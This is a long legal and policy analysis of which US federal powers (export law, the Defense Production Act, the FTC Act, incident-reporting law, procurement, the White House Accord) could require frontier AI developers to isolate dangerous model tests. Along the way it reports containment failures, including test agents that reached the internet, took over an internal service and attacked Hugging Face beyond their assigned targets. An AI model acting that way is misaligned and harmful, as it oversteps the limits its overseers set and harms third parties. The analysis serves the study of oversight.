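On 12 January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would add remote access to the activities that Commerce can regulate under the 2018 Act. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both infer from the bill's passage that the House did not think Commerce already had this power. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from the office of Sen. McCormick, one of the bill's Senate sponsors, similarly states that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access.

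The inference is reasonable but not decisive. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have, and courts give little weight to what one chamber of a later Congress thought about an older statute.

The bill has not become law. The Senate referred it to its Banking Committee in January, and Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* showed no further action as of June. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

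Even if it passes, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* will do little for containment. The House text defines remote access as access "by a foreign person" through a network, where the Secretary of Commerce finds that use of the item could pose a serious risk. Commerce would no longer have to prove that using a model is an export, but it would still have to show that the model is an item subject to export law. It would also gain no power over Americans who use the model at home.

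BIS took a different approach to remote access in a rule that took effect on 19 November. Under the rule, a company needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that they are going to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes this as an end-use control. The rule addresses Chinese companies' rental of computing power over a network by requiring a licence for the chips, so BIS did not have to claim that the rental itself is an export. This suggests that the agency saw some risk in relying on the theory behind the Anthropic letter, though it has not conceded the point. According to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), BIS says that earlier rules already restricted some remote-access arrangements.

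### The lawsuit over the order

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 to run its platform, sued the government on 23 June in federal court in Washington. The Next Web (2026) reported that it asked a judge to vacate the order. Legion has employees in Canada and says it had a contractual right to use the model. It argues, among other things, that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026).

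Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, and there is no public report of a ruling in *Legion Legaltech v. United States*. The government can argue that the case is now moot because the court has no order left to vacate. Legion could reply that Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back, and courts sometimes hear a case after a defendant has voluntarily stopped the challenged conduct, if the defendant could easily resume it.

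Legion faces another obstacle because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the general statute that lets people challenge agency action in court. A challenger therefore usually has to show that the agency exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution, not just that it made a bad decision.

So nobody knows whether the order was legal, and BIS can send another letter like it. The next company to receive one would have to decide within hours whether to comply or risk prosecution. Anthropic called the order disproportionate but complied the same evening.

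### Applying the specimen rule

One advantage of export law over most product regulation is that it can apply to an unreleased model. Such a model may even be easier to control than a released one, since the regulations exempt some software that is already widely available. However, export law applies only if there is an export.

Suppose OpenAI had run ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack, in an American data centre with only US citizens on the project. Setting up and running the test would have involved no export under any of the theories above, so OpenAI would not have needed BIS's permission, and BIS could not have demanded better isolation.

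If a model escaped by copying its own weights to a foreign server, BIS might be able to treat this as an unlicensed export, provided the weights required a licence. No general rule now requires one. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put some model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it and formally rescinded it in November. BIS could create a new control. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a holding category for items not yet on the main control list, to set one technical threshold for all developers. That would replace private letters with a public rule, but the rule would still apply only to exports.

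Frontier developers employ many foreign nationals and sell to customers worldwide. If BIS required a licence for either, it could attach containment terms. The table shows how much of the specimen rule this would achieve.

| Part of the specimen rule | What export law could provide |
|---|---|
| Isolated test environment | A licence condition, if foreign staff work on the model or foreign customers will receive it |
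| Certificate from an outside assessor | A licence condition or a term in a settlement |
| Inspection at any time | Power to examine export records and investigate suspected violations; wider access if the company accepts it as a condition |
| Report within 72 hours | A licence condition |
| Order to suspend training, testing or internal use | An immediate stop to exports and deemed exports, but not to work by US persons |
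| Fine of up to $1 million a day | Civil penalties of at least $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, as a maximum for each violation; prison for wilful violations |

BIS routinely attaches conditions when it permits exports. Under the November chip rule, US-headquartered companies can receive advanced chips in five countries without a licence, but they must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A containment condition would fit the purpose of export law reasonably well, since a model that escapes onto the internet could carry its weights or hacking tools abroad.

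But a company can refuse a licence and its conditions. It would then have to keep foreign nationals away from the model, which Rozenshtein warns could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the model's problems. Most developers would therefore have a strong reason to accept the conditions. A developer willing to use an all-American team could still run the same badly isolated test.

A settlement could go further than a licence. In 2018, the Chinese telecoms company ZTE settled a case over export violations by paying $1 billion and accepting a BIS-selected compliance team for ten years. A similar agreement with an AI developer could put assessors inside the company and give them access to its test environments. However, ZTE had admitted breaking export law, which gave BIS a legal claim to settle. A developer whose model escapes during a domestic test may not have broken export law.

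The Anthropic agreement shows that Commerce can obtain promises without proving a violation. The company's published commitments cover early government access to models, information about jailbreaks, joint research and a voluntary industry standard. None concerns isolating test environments, although Anthropic's containment failures had begun in April, two months before the negotiations. Lutnick could have asked for a promise of isolation too. If Anthropic later broke it, his main remedy would be to reimpose the export controls, whose legality is uncertain. He could not fine the company for poor isolation alone.

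### Did the episode create a licensing system?

Some critics say that the administration now licenses frontier models without a law that allows it to. Their main evidence, besides the Anthropic order, is the delayed release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to stagger the launch, and the company started with about 20 partners on 26 June (Quartz, 2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted customers' names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it did not believe this process should become "the long-term default". It released the model generally on 9 July, after CAISI had tested it.

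The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order against Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer, which makes any "voluntary" request hard to refuse. The think tank leans left, but some critics are on the right. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, has described an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, warned that restricting access to American models would depart from Trump's pro-innovation strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

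The administration denies that it licenses model releases. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received a "green light", a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted". The official said that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies" and pointed to Trump's executive order of 2 June, which disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models.

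The official's answer is legally correct, because OpenAI would not have broken any statute by launching on its original date. But a week after the launch, Kessler warned a House committee that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any developer that did not take the voluntary path. According to Sacks, the letter came after Anthropic refused a request. Together, these statements give companies good reason to treat the next request as an order.

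Some evidence weighs against the strongest version of the claim. A source told Axios for *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the GPT-5.6 release since before Anthropic shut off its models, so fear of a similar letter can't be the whole explanation for OpenAI's cooperation. A normal licensing system also has published criteria, and developers know when they must apply for a license. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, observes that CAISI already evaluates frontier models, but no published standard specifies which findings lead to which restrictions. "De facto licensing" is a fair name for the government's pressure on these two releases, though it suggests a more orderly system than existed.

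This pressure focused on release and did not address a containment failure that was happening at the same time. The agents that later attacked Hugging Face reached the public internet the day before the general release. Some of them were running on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose customers the government had just been vetting. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that officials had examined the environment where OpenAI was testing it.

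## Which other federal powers could impose containment?

Export law does not cover a hacking test that an all-American team runs in an American data centre, so the government would need a different statute to regulate one. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than a dozen legal powers to see whether they could support a system for tracking and licensing AI hardware, the training of frontier models and their release. They concluded that these powers could not support the full system, although they thought several laws could supply parts of it.

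Licensing every frontier model is a much larger undertaking than requiring an isolated test environment, so a law that could not support licensing might still support parts of the specimen rule. Since 2024, officials have abandoned one of the relevant federal powers, the Supreme Court has narrowed another, and agencies have used two more against AI developers.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the President could direct private industry to meet military needs. Congress has since widened the Act's definition of "national defense" to include homeland security and critical infrastructure protection, as Bullock and colleagues point out. A model that escapes and attacks outside systems could threaten both, so containment is at least close to the Act's subject.

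The most useful provision is section 705, which lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. BIS has mostly used it to survey industries that matter to defence. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 appeared to rely on section 705 when it told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing powerful models. The companies had to begin reporting during development, and their reports had to cover training, the security of the training process and the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. BIS proposed a quarterly reporting rule in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule.

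No court ruled on whether the order was legal. Its critics argued that the Act was about production, not restriction, an objection Bullock and colleagues considered dubious. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, take a narrower view of the Act. They describe the title that contains section 705 as a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials administer the rest, and they doubt that the title could force a company to submit a model for government testing. But they accept that section 705 is commonly understood to let officials take testimony and inspect a company's books, records and properties. A demand for containment logs looks much more like a records inspection than like a demand for the model.

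Section 705 could therefore support the 72-hour report in the specimen rule and some of the inspections. It could not support the isolation requirement, because it lets the government ask how a company isolates its models but not order the company to isolate them. The penalty for wilfully refusing to answer is a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, so the main deterrent would be the possibility of prison for its executives.

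Title I of the Act has more force. It lets the President require companies to accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work, and to allocate materials, services and facilities. In February 2026, according to press reports, Pentagon officials threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without the company's restrictions on military use. They did not carry out the threat, and doing so would have removed a developer's safeguards rather than added any. The President could in theory halt a training run by allocating its computing power to defence work. That would be a strange use of a law meant to increase supply, and the developer could resume the run once it had the computers back.

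The Act also needs periodic renewal. When Bullock and colleagues wrote, it was due to expire in September 2025. The administration turned to it in October 2026 to raise fuel output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, so it appears to be in force. The government also still uses its survey power. In November, the Pentagon and BIS announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on 3D printing for defence, Newsroom America reported. BIS could likewise send frontier developers a questionnaire about containment if the administration wanted one.

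### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis for most American sanctions, lets the President block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The President must first declare an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. In January 2024, the Commerce Department relied on this law when it proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report those who train powerful models on rented machines.

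The Act is a poor match for a badly isolated test at an American company, because the danger begins inside the United States and the test is not a transaction with anyone. The government could point to foreign shareholders or foreign victims, but it would still have to explain how a rule about sandboxes regulates foreign property. The Act also bars controls on "informational materials". According to the Harvard Law Review, this is a further weakness because models and their outputs arguably qualify.

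The Supreme Court has made a creative reading of the Act riskier. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Court held that the President's power under the Act to "regulate" imports did not include a power to impose tariffs. A containment order would not be a tax, so the decision does not directly settle whether such an order would be lawful. But the Act explicitly mentions imports, and a court that did not read the power to regulate them as including tariffs is unlikely to find a power to supervise domestic software tests.

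Commerce's rules on information technology supply chains rest largely on the same Act. A 2019 executive order lets the department block transactions involving technology from "foreign adversaries", and in 2024 the department used the rules to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. Harvard Law Review notes that the order was designed for imports. It could keep a Chinese model out of an American company's systems, but it doesn't cover how OpenAI tests a model built in the United States.

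Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 seems to offer the shutdown power that these statutes lack. It authorises the President to close or seize certain electronic devices in a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues say these might include computers and servers, but they think the law is unlikely to be used for AI oversight. Ball and Frazier reject both this law and the 1977 Act as grounds for a mandatory review of models, because courts would probably not accept such stretched readings. Congress had radio in mind in 1934, so it would take a very serious emergency to persuade a judge that the law also covers a training cluster.

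### When a broken safety promise is deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a better claim to act. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce, and it applies to most businesses whether or not the product is on sale. In 2024, Bullock and colleagues thought the FTC was unlikely to use its consumer-protection powers to license AI but might use them to track developers.

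A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead. Suppose a developer tells its business customers that it tests dangerous models only in sealed environments, while engineers leave a route to the internet open. The FTC could bring a case even if no model had used the route. In 2002, it similarly accused Microsoft of overstating the security of Passport, an online sign-in service, without alleging that anyone had broken in.

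The safety frameworks that large developers publish under California's SB 53 give the FTC more promises to hold them to. A company that departs from its framework may face a federal deception case as well as a state one. The FTC could also cite OpenAI's 30-minute target for pausing work after a serious alert. A target is weaker than a guarantee, but a company that advertised one and repeatedly missed it would have some difficulty defending itself against a deception claim.

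The FTC would still have to show that the developer's promise about containment mattered to customers. It probably did not matter to someone who pays for a chatbot to help with emails, but it might well have mattered to a bank that gives the developer's agents access to its network. The larger problem is that deception law can hold a developer only to a containment standard it has announced, so a company can avoid liability by promising less.

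### When poor containment is unfair

The FTC can bring an unfairness case even if the company made no promise. Under the Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC has applied this test to weak computer security since the mid-2000s. The hotel company Wyndham challenged this use of the test after hackers broke into its systems three times and stole customers' payment details. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the FTC could treat poor cybersecurity as unfair, even though criminals had directly caused the harm.

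Most of those cases involved harm to a company's own customers, but the FTC also has a precedent for harm to strangers, whom an escaped model could harm. Neovi ran a website called Qchex that let people create and send cheques without adequately checking that they controlled the accounts. Fraudsters used it to draw on the accounts of people who had never dealt with Neovi, and in 2010 an appeals court held the company responsible.

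The Hugging Face attack fits parts of this legal test well. People who stored data there could not have protected themselves from OpenAI's agents, because they didn't know the agents were being tested. Injury is harder to establish, because the agents reached few customers' data and much of the harm fell on Hugging Face itself. The FTC would probably rely on the words "likely to cause" and argue that the next escape could do far more damage.

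OpenAI could reply that the benefit to defenders of testing hacking skill outweighs the risk. The FTC would then have a stronger case against the poor isolation than against the test itself. OpenAI now calls training without live internet access the responsible approach, so it would struggle to argue that isolation would have destroyed the test's value.

The current Federal Trade Commission may be reluctant to act on risk alone. In December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, and found that the original complaint had not shown a violation. The case rested mainly on what users might do with the tool, which is much weaker evidence than a break-in that has happened.

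### What an FTC settlement could require

Most FTC security cases end in a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts binding duties without admitting to breaking the law. The orders usually last 20 years. Under its order, Microsoft had to set up a security programme for Passport and have an independent professional assess it every two years. The FTC finalised a similar order in 2025 against GoDaddy, a web-hosting company whose weak security had allegedly let intruders into customers' websites. Recent orders also tend to require companies to report later breaches to the FTC.

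An FTC order has to be specific. In 2018, an appeals court threw out an order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required a "reasonable" security programme without specifying what the company had to do. The FTC has since written its orders in more detail. The specimen rule's isolation terms would meet this standard fairly easily, because a judge can tell whether a test environment has a route to the internet or working credentials for an outside system.

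The FTC has also used orders to control AI systems. In 2021 it made the photo app developer Everalbum delete models trained on users' photos, after alleging that the company had misled users about facial recognition. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. A ban on testing hacking models without a certificate of isolation would be unusual, but these orders provide some precedent.

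A settlement could therefore impose nearly all of the specimen rule's requirements on one company: isolation, an outside assessor, access to logs and timely reports. It would give the FTC less power to stop a test, because unless the order contained a suspension clause, the FTC would have to ask a federal court for an injunction. The Act allows it to do this when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so it need not wait for harm.

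The FTC generally cannot fine a company for its first violation of section 5. Once the company is under an order, each violation of that order can cost it up to $53,088 at the 2025 rate, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The $53,088 figure is about a twentieth of the specimen rule's daily maximum, but the total can still be very large when a violation affects many people. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated an earlier privacy order.

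None of this would bind the company's competitors. The FTC can write a rule for a whole industry, but it must first show that the unfair or deceptive practice is widespread and then hold hearings in addition to the usual public comment. Such rules have often taken years. Until it finished a rule, the FTC would have to pursue developers one at a time.

### The FTC investigation

The FTC began investigating AI developers in the summer of 2026 and confirmed the investigation on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior official told Reuters that the inquiry covers the whole industry and includes METR, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

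On 14 October, the FTC sent civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas, to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the FTC plans to send them to other organisations. Each demand runs to about 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The marketing material would help to show deception, and the incident records could support an unfairness case. On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to a spokesperson who did not name the companies.

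FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that logs showed the AI systems in these incidents had followed instructions and had not acted on their own, according to Infobae. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that he thought developers should be liable when their instructions in a cybersecurity test lead to a hack. His claim that the systems followed instructions is contestable in the case of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had told its agents to hack only the targets in the test. But the FTC could win an unfairness case without resolving that dispute, since it would need to show that OpenAI ran the test badly, whatever the agents were trying to do.

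Infobae reported that, as of 4 November, the FTC had announced no legal action against either company and no date for the testimony. Anthropic has warned prospective investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in the design of its models. The company may just have been cautious, as companies selling shares have to be, but an FTC order could have those effects.

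Only two of the FTC's five commissioner seats are filled, both by Republicans, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*. Two are enough to act, and on 28 October they voted to order nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay, as National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* describes. The companies have 45 days to answer. The orders rest on section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the Commission demand information for a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

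The FTC used the same power in January 2024 to question OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet about their investments in one another. Without any new law, it could now send every frontier developer questions about containment failures. The answers might show whether other companies have had unpublished incidents like those California says it found at OpenAI.

### Incident reporting by critical infrastructure

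The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require companies in critical sectors to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, the same deadline as in the specimen rule. The requirement takes effect only after CISA issues a final rule. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline to complete it, so the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled in 2026.

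The 2024 proposal would probably cover the largest AI developers, because it applies to companies above a certain size in 16 sectors, including information technology. But it focuses on harm to the reporting company's own systems, so it might have required Hugging Face, but not OpenAI, to report the July break-in. It might have required OpenAI to report its agents' takeover of an internal service, which staff found on 5 July, but that would depend on whether CISA regarded a company's own agents as intruders. The agency could add incidents that a company's systems cause elsewhere, but a change that large might require another round of public comment.

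CISA would also need people to read the reports. The administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) from the Brennan Center, a frequent critic of the administration. Losses on that scale would make any new reporting scheme harder to run.

The White House has tried to get reports without waiting for CISA. In October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model being tested had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The next day, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told all AI companies that they must disclose and fix security incidents, as first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The force called this a national security obligation, but its statement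 included no enforcement mechanism or penalty, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

The request is described as mandatory but is not law. The President could make it legally binding by invoking section 705 of the Defense Production Act, and a wilful refusal to report could then be a crime. Companies already have reason to comply, because Ferguson, who co-chairs the force according to Infobae, also heads the agency that may be investigating them.

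### The government as a customer

Federal agencies can set contract terms that they could not impose as regulators. A contract could require an AI supplier to isolate its tests, admit inspectors and report escapes within 72 hours. Bullock and colleagues considered such conditions reasonably likely. If a supplier knowingly submits a false certificate of isolation to get paid, the government can recover three times its losses plus penalties under the False Claims Act.

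Courts expect a condition on a federal contract to have some connection to the purchase. In 2021, President Biden ordered many federal contractors to have their employees vaccinated against Covid-19, and several appeals courts blocked the requirement because they doubted that procurement law authorized it. Containment is more closely connected to what the government buys, since an escaped model could tamper with the code of a product that agencies use. The connection is weaker for a research prototype that the company never intends to sell.

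Agencies can also refuse to buy a company's AI products, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested the limits of that power. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract but refused to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two procurement statutes. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and prohibited contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

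Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts and got different results. On 27 August, a federal district court in California set aside the designation under section 3252 of title 10, which concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The court decided that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith was not an adversary. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* reports that the court made its injunction permanent.

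On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on section 4713 of title 41. That section covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also found no retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something hostile or deceptive, like the other conduct in the section's list.

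Anthropic has asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing. Morse's reason is that the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018, but three rulings are a small sample. The designation stands for now, although it does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

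If the ruling survives, officials could use it to impose containment. They could argue that a company whose agents can take over internal services cannot protect the models it sells, and exclude the company until it isolates its agents better. Because the statute refers to a "person" and an AI agent is not legally a person, officials would probably have to identify an employee or outside attacker who might exploit the weakness.

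Excluding a company from Pentagon contracts is still an indirect way to control it. The appeals court noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the ban, which suggests that investors did not consider the Pentagon's business essential. A developer that doesn't need the contract can give it up and keep testing as before.

### The powers compared

Officials could combine some of these laws. They could use a survey under section 705 to find containment failures, the FTC could seek an order against each company responsible, and federal agencies could make isolation a condition of their contracts. But a developer with no federal contracts and no record of harm or false promises would still have no duty to isolate its next test.

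| Law | Legal reach over unreleased models | Binding rules | Inspection | Stop order | Punishment | Staff and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Yes, for information | Reporting only | Records, testimony and premises | No | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | BIS survey staff |
| Emergency economic powers and supply-chain rules | Only with a foreign link | For covered transactions | Transaction records | For covered transactions | Fines and prison | Treasury and Commerce staff |
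| FTC Act | Yes, if the practice is unfair or deceptive | Slowly for an industry; by order for one company | Documents and testimony; outside assessors under an order | Through a court | Fines after a company breaks an order or rule | FTC investigators; assessors the company pays |
| 2022 incident-reporting law | Unclear until CISA issues a final rule | Reporting only | Subpoenas to companies that fail to report | No | Court action to enforce a subpoena | CISA, with a third fewer staff |
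| Federal procurement | If the contract covers them | By contract | By contract | Can end purchases, but not the company's other work | Lost sales; triple damages for false claims | The purchasing agency |

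## What can federal agencies check today, and on what terms?

Federal officials can test an unreleased model if its developer lets them, but no statute requires the developer to do so. Most existing arrangements cover what a model can do, and officials have had much less chance to examine how the developer contains it.

### Testing by agreement

Government testing of frontier models began with agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), an online wiki. The institute is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had just said that people needed somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, but "we're not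 going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment. Within days, the announcement disappeared from NIST's website. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported that CAISI's staff were told to take the page down but not why.

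The centre has since changed its name again to match the president's preferred term for AI, though NIST's website still uses both names. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes the centre's agreements with developers as voluntary. The centre leads only unclassified evaluations and concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

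An evaluation of this kind can measure how well a model hacks, but it cannot show whether the developer's own hacking tests have a route to the internet. The developer can also stop cooperating at any time. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton 2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, gives this as a main reason to make testing mandatory. It also notes that the June order against Anthropic did not result from a systematic evaluation, and that the officials who heard about the jailbreak had not taken part in the earlier testing.

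### Early access under the June order

According to The Next Web, a draft executive order would have given CAISI a formal mandate, created a framework for evaluating frontier models before release, and set reporting requirements for the companies that build them. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May, saying he worried that the order might weaken America's lead in AI.

The order he signed on 2 June gave the leading role to other agencies. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office says the order requires the Treasury Secretary and the heads of CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Their agencies also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

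The order provides for government access to a model up to 30 days before its public release, according to fn-post's *Artificial intelligence policy* (2026), a blog. But it disclaims mandatory licensing, so a company that offers no access can still release its model.

A review thirty days before release comes late for containment during development. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to its first partners on 26 June, so a review thirty days earlier would have fallen on 27 May, the day after agents in OpenAI's training runs got unauthorised internet access. The research model that took part in the Hugging Face attack would not have been reviewed, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

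On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to clarify how the government would treat frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials kept the resulting framework private, which annoyed smaller developers. Their complaint is fair, since nobody can follow rules they haven't seen. Secrecy also removes the threat of public embarrassment, the main sanction behind a voluntary promise. If the framework includes a commitment to isolate tests and a company breaks it, outsiders can't know.

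### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is public and includes a commitment on containment. Trump signed the one-page text on 29 September with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The Accord therefore leaves out Microsoft, whose models CAISI considered important enough to test.

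Each signatory promises internal controls to "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The Hugging Face attack would be a clear failure to do this.

But the promise describes a result and leaves the method to the company. An inspector applying the specimen rule can check for specific things before a test starts, such as a route to the internet. Under the Accord, the clearest evidence of a breach would be a model that had already escaped.

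The companies arrange their own verification. An internal team checks that the controls work, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes a separate assessment, and a committee of independent directors receives reports from both. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not establish a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies are supposed to meet and develop standards themselves.

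This closely resembles how listed companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of the board. In finance, however, the law requires the outside audit, an oversight board inspects the auditors, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The Accord has no such legal backing. Companies will also pay the auditors who assess them, and Sexton warns that private AI auditors paid this way could become rubber stamps.

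Another problem is that the auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. An auditor might have confirmed that the download connection in OpenAI's hacking test worked as designed without asking whether a dangerous test should have had one.

Under the Accord, a company promises to fix any problem an assessment finds. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord sets no penalty for failing to do so and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Axios reporter Basu (2026) summarized the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

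The FTC might still bring a deception case against a signatory that never set up the controls, though the promise's general wording would make the case harder to prove. The six companies have also accepted, at least in principle, that the same duties could become compulsory, since the text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force in a social media post. It is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other leaders: FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. According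 to Hindustan Times, Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, and David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are outside participants.

The Force rests on the president's announcement and a charter that the press has described. These can organise the president's own advisers, but they give them no new power over private companies. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, objected that the Force lacked a lasting strategy backed by congressional authorisation. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that the administration isn't presenting the Force as a conventional regulator. As a group, the Force cannot inspect a laboratory, stop a test or fine anyone. Its members keep the powers of their own offices, and Ferguson's are the most useful because the FTC can demand documents and sue.

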